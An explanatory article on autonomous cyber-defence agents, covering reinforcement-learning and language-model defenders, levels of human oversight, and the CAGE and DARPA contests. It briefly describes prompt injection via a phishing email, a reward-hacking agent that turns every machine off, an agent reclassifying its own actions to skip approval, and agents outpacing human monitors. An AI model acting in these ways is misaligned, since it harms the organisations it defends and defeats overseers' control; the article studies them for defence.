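# Autonomous cyber agents: how they act, how they advise people, and who decides

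## What an autonomous cyber agent is, and where people stand in its decisions

An autonomous cyber agent is software that observes a computer system and chooses actions on it without a person specifying each step. The system may be one server or the whole network of a hospital, a bank or an army headquarters. A defending agent can lock an account, stop a program, disconnect a machine or set up a decoy to waste an intruder's time. An attacking agent looks for a way into the system and then tries to get further in. Either kind can also recommend a step to a person instead of acting.

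People who protect such systems have three standard aims: confidentiality (data stay secret), integrity (data stay correct) and availability (services stay up). These aims often conflict. For example, unplugging a server protects the secrets on it but also makes its services unavailable. Such conflicts are a large part of why defence is hard to automate.

### Definitions

There is no agreed definition of an autonomous cyber agent. In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute in London, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) found that the phrase means "markedly different things to different people". The definitions they collected differ on the agent's tasks, the limits of where it operates, how far it may act on its own decisions,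 and what people still do.

Under a working definition from CSET and CETaS, an autonomous cyber defence system hardens an organisation's machines, manages its network, detects threats, and responds to and recovers from intrusions, all "without direct human tasking". It works out its own course of action from what it observes. It stays inside the organisation's network and does not attack outsiders. People design, test and audit the system, but they no longer assign it individual tasks.

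Other definitions are more demanding. A NATO research group quoted by Lohn and colleagues wanted agents that hide on military networks and destroy enemy malware mostly by themselves, arguing that human experts "will always be scarce on the battlefield". *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, a 2024 paper by Cheah, Stone and colleagues on protecting military vehicles, defines an autonomous cyber agent as a system that detects an attack and responds in real time without human intervention. Taken literally, this definition excludes any agent that waits for approval, but most of the people CSET and CETaS consulted regarded partial autonomy as a necessary step towards full autonomy.

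The working definition requires courses of action that are "safe, proportionate and effective", so an agent that wiped the wrong machine would not, strictly speaking, count as autonomous cyber defence. This requirement suits a research goal but is awkward for describing real software, some of which fails. Defining an agent by what it does, regardless of how well it does it, avoids the problem.

An autonomous cyber agent works out its response during an incident, whereas older security automation carries out a response that a person chose beforehand. A fixed rule might lock an account after five wrong passwords. A playbook combines such rules into a procedure for a whole type of incident, and commercial products can run one automatically. Both can run unattended, so that ability alone does not distinguish an agent. Cheah and colleagues credit rule-based methods with high confidence and rigorous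 mathematical foundations. They look further because someone must first model the system in detail, which takes rare knowledge, and because fixed procedures adapt poorly to novel attacks.

The boundary is not sharp. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks, describes planning agents, which keep a model of the network up to date and reason from it and their goals to build a sequence of steps. Most current research, though, concerns agents with a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. Training produces this rule, so nobody writes it by hand.

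### How an agent chooses

Every agent repeats a cycle in which it takes in an observation (alerts, logs, a list of who has logged in), chooses an action, and carries it out. The next observation reflects whatever the action changed. Observations are nearly always incomplete and may be false, because careful intruders leave few traces and some plant misleading ones. An agent can choose its actions using either of two kinds of learned policy.

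Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The agent begins by choosing actions more or less at random in a simulated network. After each choice, the simulator calculates the result and returns a number called the reward, which is low if an intruder has taken over an important server or if ordinary users have lost service. Another program then adjusts the policy to make the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. The trained policy is a neural network that takes in numbers and outputs one action from a fixed list. In the second of the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests for defending agents, the list had 158 actions across thirteen simulated computers, by the CSET report's count. Typical actions were cleaning a particular machine or setting up a decoy. The winning agent considered only 36 of the 158 actions.

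Such a policy is very fast. When the same researchers adapted the winner's code to time it, choosing an action took about a millisecond. The narrowness that makes it fast also causes its faults. The shape of the neural network fixes the list of actions before training begins, and according to the CSET report, it is unclear how to add a new computer to the agent's defenses once training has begun. Agents of this kind also struggle when the attacker's tactics or the computer network change slightly, and they don't explain their actions. Training improves performance on whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the designer meant. For example, an agent rewarded only for keeping malware off every machine can succeed by turning every machine off.

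The agent also has to practise somewhere it can't do harm. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask the Expert* that an RL agent exploring freely will badly degrade service for normal users before it finds reasonable behaviour.

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools. It plans in text and acts by calling the tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists the usual parts: the model, external tools, outside sources of data, a memory and a planning workflow. In rough outline, each cycle begins when a program puts the latest alerts into words and passes them to the model. The model writes an assessment and names a tool, perhaps a log search or a command that disables an account. The program runs the tool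 and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The agent can do whatever its tools and permissions allow, in combinations that nobody specified beforehand.

A language model is attractive because it already has broad knowledge of security, needs no practice on the particular network, and can give a reason for each action. But it can also hallucinate, meaning that it produces a plausible statement without any basis, and it can take different actions in response to identical prompts. Because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text, an outsider can also insert instructions into the data, which is called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

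Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, tested RL and LLM agents in a later CAGE simulation. With RL agents in every defending role, an experiment took 45 seconds on average. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in every role, it took 4,705 seconds, about 104 times as long. The RL team also scored far better, averaging −493 against −2,547 on a scale that counts penalties for users' lost service.

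The comparison somewhat favours RL. The reported times exclude training, the RL agents had trained on the same simulation, and the experimenters left the scoring rule out of the language model's prompt because real defenders do not have one. GPT-4o-mini also dates from 2024, so the gap in scores may be out of date. The gap in speed seems more likely to last, because a large model does far more arithmetic per decision than a small trained network.

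The advantage of the language models was that they gave a written reason for every action. Castro and colleagues could sort the reasons for 499 steps of one agent's play into four intelligible groups, such as checking for trouble when no alert had come in. Some of the reasons were wrong. The agent sometimes confused which fellow defender had sent a warning. In one set of trials, the prompt did not define the action "Remove", and the model assumed that it disconnected a machine, when it actually erases malicious processes. A stated reason is useful because it gives a human reviewer something to check, but the reviewer still has to check it.

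The comparison has given different results for attackers. *COHORT* cites experiments in another simulated network where language models, with no training on that network, matched or beat purpose-trained RL attackers.

Martinez and colleagues try to combine the two kinds by using the language model only during training. Every tenth training round, it receives a sample of the RL agent's recent failures and recommends a remedy for the affected machines. The RL agent still makes every choice itself, and receives a bonus of at most 0.01 when its choice matches the advice. The researchers discard the language model after training, so the finished defender is as fast as any other RL policy and has no text channel for an attacker to exploit. Against one simulated attacker in the second CAGE environment, the guided agent scored −61.3 after 100,000 training steps, while ordinary RL scored −89.7. By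 300,000 steps the gap had narrowed, with scores of −17.9 and −21.5, so in that setting the advice mainly reduced the amount of training needed.

### One login, four arrangements

Suppose any of these agents outputs the instruction "disconnect the payroll server". If the output goes to the network controls, the server is disconnected, but if it goes to a screen, a person reads it as a suggestion. Output that informs or recommends a choice a person still makes is called decision support. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that execute actions over time from systems "simply providing advice or outputs". The organisation, not the learned policy, determines which kind of system an agent is by choosing what to connect its output to and what permissions to grant.

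In an everyday case, somebody logs in to a company's payroll server with a clerk's password at ten past two on a Thursday morning. The login comes from a country where the company has no staff, and the account begins opening salary files it has not used for months. An intruder may have stolen the password, or the clerk may be on holiday and finishing Friday's pay run from a hotel. Under its policy, the agent chooses to disconnect the server.

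In an **advice-only** arrangement, the agent sends the analyst on call an alert, the evidence and a recommendation. She can follow the recommendation, ring the clerk, lock only the one account, or decide that the alert is nothing. She has to carry out any response herself, and none happens until she does. If she takes forty minutes to wake up and read the alert, a real intruder has had that long with the salary files. She is formally free to choose any of these options, but people tend to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

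With **approval before action**, or a human in the loop, the agent prepares the disconnection and asks the analyst for permission. This saves her some typing, but the server stays connected until she answers. It also narrows her decision. With advice only, she was working out what to do about a strange login. Now she is approving or refusing one remedy, and if the request doesn't show the evidence and the milder options, she may never consider them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this arrangement for "high impact or state-changing actions", which surely include taking payroll offline the day before payday. According to CyberScoop's report on the guidance from the directorate and its partners, system designers should decide which actions count as high-impact, not the agent. An agent that could reclassify its own actions as minor could act without approval.

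In **action under watch**, or with a human on the loop, the agent disconnects the server at ten past two and the analyst sees the action in a live feed. She can no longer prevent it, but she can reconnect the server, halt the agent's next step or shut the agent down. She has to keep up to do this, and if the agent takes thirty steps in the minute she needs to understand one, she cannot oversee it effectively. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agentic systems can outpace human monitoring.

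In **unattended action**, or with a human out of the loop, nobody approves the disconnection or watches in time to intervene. The analyst arrives at nine, finds the server offline and reads the log. She can restore the connection and tighten the agent's limits, but the server has already been offline for seven hours, and the disconnection has either stopped an intruder or made the pay run fail. Somebody had earlier given the agent permission to disconnect servers, without knowing about this login. The Australian Signals Directorate would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Disconnecting a server is reversible in the sense that it can be reconnected, but the effects of late wages are harder to undo.

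One agent can occupy several of these positions at once. It might demand a second proof of identity without supervision, lock the clerk's account while a person watches, and need approval before it disconnects or wipes the server. The CSET report suggests setting the level of autonomy by the complexity of each action and the impact of an error. The level can also change over time. The directorate wants autonomy to increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature", according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Each organisation has to decide for itself how much evidence that requires.

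### The case for delegating, and the worry

The main argument for letting an agent act is speed. Lohn and colleagues use the example of HermeticWiper, malware that Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of the February 2022 invasion. It disabled computers by deleting the software they need to start up. Engineers analysed it within hours and told the world how to recognise it, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war. An agent could make the response faster, but it would lose most of that advantage if it had to wait for a person at every step.

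Alert volume and staff shortages are also reasons to delegate work to autonomous agents. A security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to alerts, may face more alerts than its analysts can examine carefully, and the Australian Signals Directorate describes manual ways of working as increasingly strained. The CSET report cites a 2022 count of 700,000 unfilled cyber jobs in the United States and a 2021 finding that half of British businesses lacked basic security skills. Those figures are old, but the shortages they describe explain why interest in delegation grew when it did.

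However, speed does not always decide the outcome. Copying large files takes time even for a machine, according to the CSET report, and automated attackers may go slowly on purpose to avoid notice. A defender can sometimes slow the network down, or switch to manual control, until people have caught up. In the payroll case, people are much more likely to have time to step in if the intruder needs four days rather than four minutes.

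The agent might itself do damage. The CSET report lists temporarily stopping a service and permanently wiping a user's computer among the risky actions, and adds that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act without further approval. Cheah and colleagues note that in a vehicle, an emergency brake signal is always an anomaly but not always an attack, and that a defence that filtered out engine control messages could itself endanger people. An attacker who understood the agent might also fake the signs of an intrusion so that the agent's response causes an outage.

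A mistaken action can also affect someone else's system. The suspicious login may come from a computer at a dentist's practice that the intruder broke into first, and an agent that strikes back would attack that computer. This is a good reason for the CSET and CETaS definition to be limited to the organisation's own network. Even within that network, CSET and CETaS expected agents to fail occasionally in ways that leave it unclear who is at fault. When they published in June 2023, they knew of no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

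### Contests without people

By then, machines had already worked without human help in a contest where mistakes could only lose them points. On 4 August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven machines, each built by a different team, found flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, proved the flaws by exploiting them, and patched their own copies, all on a purpose-built network with no outside connection. The final lasted about eleven hours; DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) gives "almost 10 hours", while the agency's programme page, *CGC*, gives "nearly twelve". Machines scored points for protecting their computers and for keeping the software working, so they could not defend themselves simply by shutting everything down. The winner, Mayhem,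 earned its makers $2 million and was the first machine invited to the human hacking tournament at the DEF CON convention. The CSET report finds almost no machine learning in the contest and describes the techniques as mostly prescribed by humans.

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, brought in language models and replaced the simplified test programs of 2016 with real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalist systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The teams could not touch their systems during the run, as *PatchIsland* (2026) explains, but the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition.

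## The CAGE challenges: training defenders in a simulated network

The CAGE challenges are public contests for programs that defend a simulated computer network against an intruder who already has a foothold in it. DARPA's machines competed at finding and patching software flaws, but a CAGE defender's task is closer to the payroll case. When a computer looks suspicious, the defender can keep watching it, clean it up or take it out of service. Before an episode begins, the organisers decide what counts as damage and how the attacker behaves, and the entrants build and train their defenders. Once it begins, nobody approves or corrects the defender's choices.

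### Four rounds on one simulator

The Technical Cooperation Programme (TTCP), a defence research partnership between the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, runs the CAGE challenges. CAGE stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation ("gym" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for a practice environment). Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group says the challenges aim to draw AI researchers into the field and support practical demonstrations of autonomous cyber operations.

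Every round uses an open-source simulator called CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym). It keeps a model of the network, including who controls each machine. At each step, the attacker and the defender both choose an action, and the simulator works out the results, partly by chance.

The first four CAGE rounds opened in August 2021, April 2022, September 2022 and February 2024, according to the organisers' rules for the fourth round, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*. The first two required a single defender for a small business network. The third required several defenders for a network of drones, and the fourth required five defenders to protect a larger military network together.

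In the first two rounds, the organisers ran each entry against three scripted attackers in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, with 1,000 episodes for every combination. Team Mindrake won the first round, according to the survey *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023). *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the team's worst average score as −8.09, over 100 steps against the most direct attacker. Entries lost 10 points for every step in which the key server was compromised, so the paper concludes that on average the server was never compromised. This slightly overstates the result, because the score shows only that there was less than one such step per episode on average, and the server could still have been compromised in some episodes.

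### The second challenge

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' account of the second round, usually known as CAGE 2. The network supports a factory and has thirteen machines in three subnets, or sections. The user subnet has five ordinary machines. The enterprise subnet has three servers that support them, plus the machine the defender works from. The operational subnet has three more machines and the operational server, which the factory depends on.

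The red agent, or simulated attacker, begins with full control of one user machine and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt its service. It has to break into each new machine, usually with limited rights, and then raise those rights to full control. The organisers wrote three versions. B-line has the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route. Meander starts with no information about the network and takes over each subnet thoroughly before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can leave a healthy network alone.

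The blue agent, or defender, picks one action per step, which can be to do nothing. Monitor sweeps the whole network for signs of trouble, and Analyse examines one machine closely. The defender can also set up a decoy, a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. Remove clears out malicious processes, but it fails once the attacker has full control of the machine. Restore returns a machine to a known safe state whatever access the attacker has, but it interrupts the machine's service.

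There are several types of decoy, so eleven actions in total need a target. Each can be used on any of the thirteen machines, and two more actions need no target, which gives the 145 that Kiely and colleagues count. The CSET report's figure of 158 would fit one further action per machine. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, built versions of the same scenario with 16 to 61 machines, and the number of actions grew with the network from 178 to 673.

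### The formal model, and what the defender cannot see

Researchers describe this kind of task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It is a mathematical model of an agent that chooses one action after another while seeing only part of the situation. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write it as a list of seven parts:

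(S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ)

In CAGE 2 they mean the following.

- S is the set of possible states. One state s is a complete description of the network at one step, including every machine the attacker controls.
- A is the set of the defender's actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state s and the defender's action a. The attacker's behaviour sits inside P, because the model treats everything except the defender as part of the environment.
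- R is the reward, a single number per step.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s, a) is the probability of receiving observation o.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the network got there. A policy π gives the probability of each action after an observation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards from step t onward:

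G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The defender sees only alerts, not s, and alerts can be missing. In CAGE 2, Monitor misses about 5% of break-ins. The defender also does not know which attacker it is facing. *Beyond CAGE* (2022), a study of how well such defenders generalise, lists this and noisy observations as the contest's two main difficulties. A single observation can also omit something important that an earlier one contained, so giving an agent some memory helps. The team that later won the fourth round kept a flag on every suspicious machine until its agents had cleaned it.

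The simulator, by contrast, tracks the true state and uses it to calculate the reward. This is possible only in training, because on a real network nobody would know for certain which machines the intruder held.

### How the reward teaches a policy when to act

At every step of CAGE 2 the defender receives

r = −0.1 × (h − 1) − v − B − 10D

where h is the number of compromised hosts (ordinary machines), v is the number of compromised servers, B is 1 if the defender restores a machine and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if the attacker disrupts operations and 0 otherwise. "Compromised" means that the attacker has full control. The formula subtracts one host because the defender can never evict the attacker from the machine where it starts. The best possible score is zero.

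Suppose the attacker controls three hosts and one server, ten steps remain, and the attacker does nothing further. If the defender also does nothing, the penalty at each step is 0.2 for the hosts and 1 for the server, for a total of 12.0. If the defender restores the server immediately and the restore takes effect from the second step, the penalty is 2.2 in the first step, including 1 for the restore, and 0.2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 4.0.

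| Defender's choice | Calculation | Cost over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything | 10 × 1.2 | 12.0 |
| Restore the server at step 1 | 2.2 + 9 × 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Restore the server at step 5 | 4 × 1.2 + 2.2 + 5 × 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Restore the server at step 9 | 8 × 1.2 + 2.2 + 0.2 | 12.0 |
| Restore one host at step 1, leave the server | 2.2 + 9 × 1.1 | 12.1 |

The defender loses one point for each step it delays restoring the server, and by step 9 restoring it no longer improves the score. Restoring an ordinary host is never worthwhile in this example, because the defender loses 1 point to save only 0.9. If the server is the operational one and the attacker uses it to disrupt the factory from step 6 onward, the defender loses 62.0 points by not restoring it.

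The agent has to learn all this from the reward. Most of the successful entries used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each return with the one it predicted and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Over enough episodes, the difference between total penalties of 4.0 and 12.0 raises the probability of restoring a server early. An agent that counted only the current step would never restore anything, because restoring raises that step's penalty from 1.2 to 2.2. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the value Mujtaba and colleagues used, the totals become 3.9 and 11.5, so restoring early is still better.

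The formula also implies how sure the defender should be before it acts. With ten steps left, restoring a compromised server saves 9 points and carries a 1-point penalty, so a restore is worthwhile if the chance of compromise exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. With 100 steps left, the threshold falls to about 1%. These thresholds are low because the penalty is small. Mujtaba and colleagues describe it as one step of service disruption. Rebuilding a real payroll server could take much longer, and an agent trained with the CAGE 2 penalty would rebuild it on suspicions that most analysts would want to check first. An organisation with different priorities needs different weights, or some way to adjust the trained agent.

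The example leaves out the attacker's next move, which usually makes early action more valuable. A compromised host directly adds a penalty of only 0.1 per step, but the attacker can also use it to reach the servers. The Remove action and decoys carry no penalty. A policy that catches the attacker before it gains full control, or keeps it busy with decoys, can therefore avoid both the damage and the penalty for a restore.

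### Who won the second challenge

The organisers received eighteen entries. Each entry's final score was the sum of its average scores for every combination of attacker and episode length. The winner, from Cardiff University, scored −54.57, and Keeping it RL came second with −56.90 (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*).

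Cardiff's defender was hierarchical, with one policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a selector that decided which should act. Keeping it RL was an ensemble of ensembles, in which many separately trained policies voted. Kiely and colleagues found that hierarchical entries did best on most tests, followed by ensembles and then single policies. They argue that a hierarchical agent can keep a specialist for each attacker instead of compromising between them, as a single policy must. But not all hierarchical entries did well. Over 100 steps against Meander, Cardiff's agent averaged between −16 and −17, while another averaged about −58.

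The best agents also reached similar scores in different ways. Cardiff's agent analysed machines and removed the intruder early. The agents in second and third place relied heavily on decoys, which take one step to set up and usually waste at least two of the attacker's. Against Sleep, almost every entry scored a perfect zero, so those agents had learned not to restore healthy machines.

Learned defenders looked clearly stronger than hand-written ones in this round, though the hand-written baseline was weak. *Beyond CAGE* reports that the organisers' basic PPO agent did much better by every measure than their hand-written agent, which could only restore and so took a penalty each time it acted. The winning entry was partly hand-written, since it used a fixed rule to choose between two learned specialists. The only entry without a neural network searched ahead through possible moves. It scored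 lowest and was too slow to finish the evaluation.

The organisers concluded that deep reinforcement learning was "a suitable candidate" for autonomous cyber defence, and called for more complex scenarios.

### Five defenders in the fourth challenge

The fourth round, CAGE 4, was more complex. In a fictional conflict, the defenders protect a base that coordinates drone patrols. Two deployed networks have two security zones each, with one blue agent per zone. A fifth agent covers the three zones at headquarters. Nobody defends the contractor network, where the attacker starts and always keeps a foothold. Each zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, and the numbers change between episodes.

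In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain that the defence is divided among several agents because a single one does not scale well to a large enterprise network. But each defender then sees only its own part of the network, and those that can message one another are limited to eight bits per message, enough for one of 256 values.

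CAGE 4 also measures damage differently. Simulated users, called green agents, work on every machine, and the defenders lose points when these users cannot do their work or reach a service. During a mission, the defenders lose 10 points instead of 1 for each failed piece of work in the active operational zone. Users sometimes set off false alarms or let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. Actions also take time, with a Remove lasting three steps and a Restore five. The organisers scored each entry by its average over 100 episodes of 500 steps against a scripted attacker.

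Hand-written defenders won this time. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audits the contest and its leading defenders, and its figures put the results on one scale.

| Defender | How it chooses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | Hand-written rules | −113.81 |
| Second place | Hand-written rules | −118.46 |
| H-MARL Expert, published after the contest | Learned, hierarchical | −129.53 |
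| KEEP, fifth of 14 | Learned, graph-based | −193.68 |
| No defence | None | −6,592.68 |

King and colleagues built KEEP, which they describe as the best entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) presents H-MARL Expert, which would have come third. Learned agents had therefore nearly caught up with the best rules within months, and even KEEP avoided about 97% of the loss that an undefended network suffers. Still, two years after CAGE 2 seemed to favour learning, several teams wrote rules that beat every learned entry. According to King and colleagues, the organisers' explanation is that most learned entries could not adapt to a network that changed size in every episode.

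The benefit of cooperation among the five agents is less clear. King and colleagues trained five separate instances of one design. The agent at headquarters, which had the largest area to watch, learned to analyse machines more often, while the other four concentrated on firewall rules. This division of labour was sensible, but it came from separate training, and the researchers left better communication between agents to future work. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, did not use the message channel. They found they could train one agent and deploy copies of it in different parts of the network, with better results than their standard agents.

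CAGE 4 gives all five defenders the same reward, based on the whole network, so an agent can make a good choice and still lose points because of trouble in another zone. Dudman and Bull therefore trained each agent with a separate reward based on its own segment. There is reasonable evidence that five policies can divide up a large network, but much less evidence that they benefit from communicating.

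### How much weight a score can bear

The 4.65-point gap between first and second place in CAGE 4 may be due to chance. KEEP, like many learned agents, draws its actions at random from the probabilities in its policy, so its score changes from run to run. Rice and colleagues estimated that an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the leading entries' scores varied as much, the gap is too small to show which entry was better.

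Chance in training also affects the scores. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's published training program and trained the agent three times from scratch. The three versions finished with scores of about −317, −219 and −190. It is therefore hard to predict from one published score what another team would get from the same method.

The auditors also found that each Restore order loses the defender one point, as it did in CAGE 2, although the penalty tables in the organisers' rules omit this. KEEP restores about 77 machines per episode, and the penalties for doing so make up 41% of its loss. When the auditors ran KEEP and H-MARL side by side, the two scores differed by about 51 points, 40 of which came from the difference in restore penalties.

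The penalty for a restore applies even when the restore never happens. If an agent receives an order while it is still busy with another action, CybORG discards the new order without an error message. KEEP and H-MARL check whether they are busy, but an agent that relies on the documented observations cannot, because those observations omit that information. Rice and colleagues suspect that this affected the language-model defender of Castro and colleagues. Castro's team sorted the reasons that agent gave for 499 steps. In 101 of those steps, the agent wrote that it was still setting up a decoy but ordered an analysis anyway.

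The maintainers reply that the simulator works as they intended, and the rules do require agents to wait. Rice and colleagues accept the design but argue that the simulator should return an error and show agents when they are busy.

The same defect matters for human oversight. Rice and colleagues simulated a supervisor with a simple program that could see the true state of the network and ordered a restore wherever it found an intruder. Against a harsher attacker, when the program issued orders immediately, only 60.5% of them took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL. When it waited until the agent was free, nearly all of them took effect, and scores improved by 173 points per episode with KEEP and 316 with H-MARL. A person on the loop who clicks "restore" while the agent is busy could easily believe that the order had gone through, which makes their oversight much less useful.

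### When the network changes

A standard neural network has a fixed place for each machine and each action, so it can learn that trouble in position seven requires action forty without learning why. If somebody then renumbers the machines, the network applies what it learned to the wrong ones.

Keeping it RL designed tests of this kind, and King and colleagues took them further. When they changed the position of every machine in CAGE 2, the score of one of their own agents with fixed positions fell from −57.30 in the normal game to −1,950.72, about what random actions score.

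KEEP's design avoids the problem by representing the network as a graph, with machines as points and their connections as lines. It applies the same calculation to every machine and its neighbours, and scores each possible action on that machine. A new machine adds a point to the graph but needs no new inputs. Renumbering changed the scores of King's two graph-based agents by less than 2%, and adding or removing one machine usually had a small effect, but both agents had real difficulty with eight extra user machines. This flexibility modestly lowered their scores in the normal game, to −60.14 and −62.08, compared with Cardiff's −54.57.

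Even CAGE 4 networks are small compared with those of a large company, as King and colleagues acknowledge. Mujtaba and colleagues enlarged the CAGE 2 network and trained new agents for each size, but scores still fell as the number of machines rose. The episodes also lengthened from 200 to 500 steps, so network size may not explain the whole decline.

### When the attacker changes

An attacker can make a trained defender perform worse just by slowing down. King and colleagues altered B-line and Meander so that each had a 50% chance of doing nothing on every turn. This should make defence easier, and the agent King's team tested scored about the same or better, but Cardiff's winner did roughly twenty times worse in the worst case. Its selector mistook the slowed Meander for B-line and chose the wrong specialist. The use of separate specialists, which had won the contest, depended on attackers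 behaving exactly as they had in training.

Rice and colleagues gave the CAGE 4 attacker the same moves but made it quicker to take full control and more likely to cause damage. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. Part of the drop came from the attacker being more destructive, which would make any defender lose more. But with a scripted supervisor that could see the network's true state, KEEP scored −328, so most of the extra damage was avoidable.

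Both experiments used attackers that people had written. In October 2026, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos trained the attacker as well, in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*. They returned to CAGE 2, froze the Cardiff and KEEP defenders, and let the attacker practise against each. In some tests, they also let it flood a machine with traffic and use a stealthier break-in that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

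Neither B-line nor Meander ever disrupted the operational server. The learned attacker, using only the original moves, disrupted it in 66% of steps against Cardiff's agent and never against KEEP. The original moves were therefore enough to exploit a weakness in Cardiff's agent that the contest's attackers had not exposed. KEEP's graph-based policy was more robust, but when the attacker had both new abilities, it disrupted the server in 63% of steps against KEEP.

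Potteiger and colleagues then trained KEEP further against a mix of the new attacker and the two old ones. The numbers below are the average score per episode and the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted operations.

| Attacker facing KEEP | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | −14.9 (0%) | −21.2 (0%) |
| Meander | −16.8 (0%) | −18.8 (0%) |
| Learned attacker with both new abilities | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) |

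Retraining nearly closed the gap, though the agent then did slightly worse against the old attackers. In a separate test with only the stealthier break-in, disruption still occurred in 8% of steps with the retrained agent. The researchers did not retrain Cardiff's agent because its hand-written selector did not fit their method.

The attacker had considerable advantages. Each version practised for 12,500 episodes against an unchanging copy of its opponent, and the researchers kept the best of four training runs. A real intruder would seldom get that many attempts unless it had stolen or reproduced the defender. The simulated attacker also needed a reward that experts had designed around the stages of an intrusion. With CAGE 2's own attacker reward and both new abilities, a learned attacker succeeded in only 24% of steps against Cardiff's agent and 15% against KEEP. Real attackers bring their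 own expertise, though.

Some former entrants have drawn the same lesson about scripted opponents. Chris Hicks and Myles Foley worked on the agent that won the first round. In the 2026 paper by Hicks and colleagues, based on a workshop of 25 specialists, they and their co-authors warn that simplistic or predictable attackers produce brittle defenders, which are unlikely to do well on real networks. They consider the way researchers set up the task a bigger obstacle than the training algorithm. One remedy is to train attacker and defender against each other continually. Potteiger and colleagues completed one cycle of this training, then tested the retrained KEEP against the attacker it had just trained against. A new attacker trained against the retrained KEEP would be a harder test.

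## Changing a trained defender's priorities during an attack

A defender trained by reinforcement learning protects the systems that its reward covers. Mujtaba and colleagues left three important servers out of the CAGE 2 reward, and the defender they trained did nothing for those servers. By the researchers' main measure, the servers suffered as much damage as they did under a program that only watched the network.

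An organisation's priorities can also change faster than it can retrain its defender. A company may care most about keeping payroll running the day before payday, but a week later it may care most about keeping salary records secret. Training a new defender takes hours or days even in simulation, which is too long during an attack.

### Secrecy or service

Suppose an intruder has control of the database server behind the payroll system. Restoring the server from a clean copy removes the intruder and protects the salary records, but staff cannot submit their hours or get their payslips until the server is back. Leaving it running keeps payroll going but lets the intruder copy the records.

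Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, built a measure of damage around a similar payroll system. Staff reach it through a web server, log in through an authentication server and get their payslips from a database server. The measure is a weighted sum over the three aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability:

damage = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ × cost(i, j)

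Here nⱼ is the number of times the attacker disrupts server j, cost(i, j) is the harm each disruption of server j does to aim i, and wᵢ is the weight on that aim, with all weights adding up to 1. Dividing by the worst possible total gives a figure between 0 and 1.

Suppose each attack on the web server does 1 point of damage to availability and 1 to integrity, but none to confidentiality. Ten attacks then do 6.7 points of weighted damage if the three weights are equal. The total is 9 if availability has a weight of 0.8 and the other two aims 0.1 each, but only 4 if confidentiality has 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. Cadet and colleagues suggest a high weight on availability for emergency services, and more emphasis on confidentiality for a company with trade secrets or private customer data. Choosing these weights requires judgements about the organisation that cannot come from a simulator.

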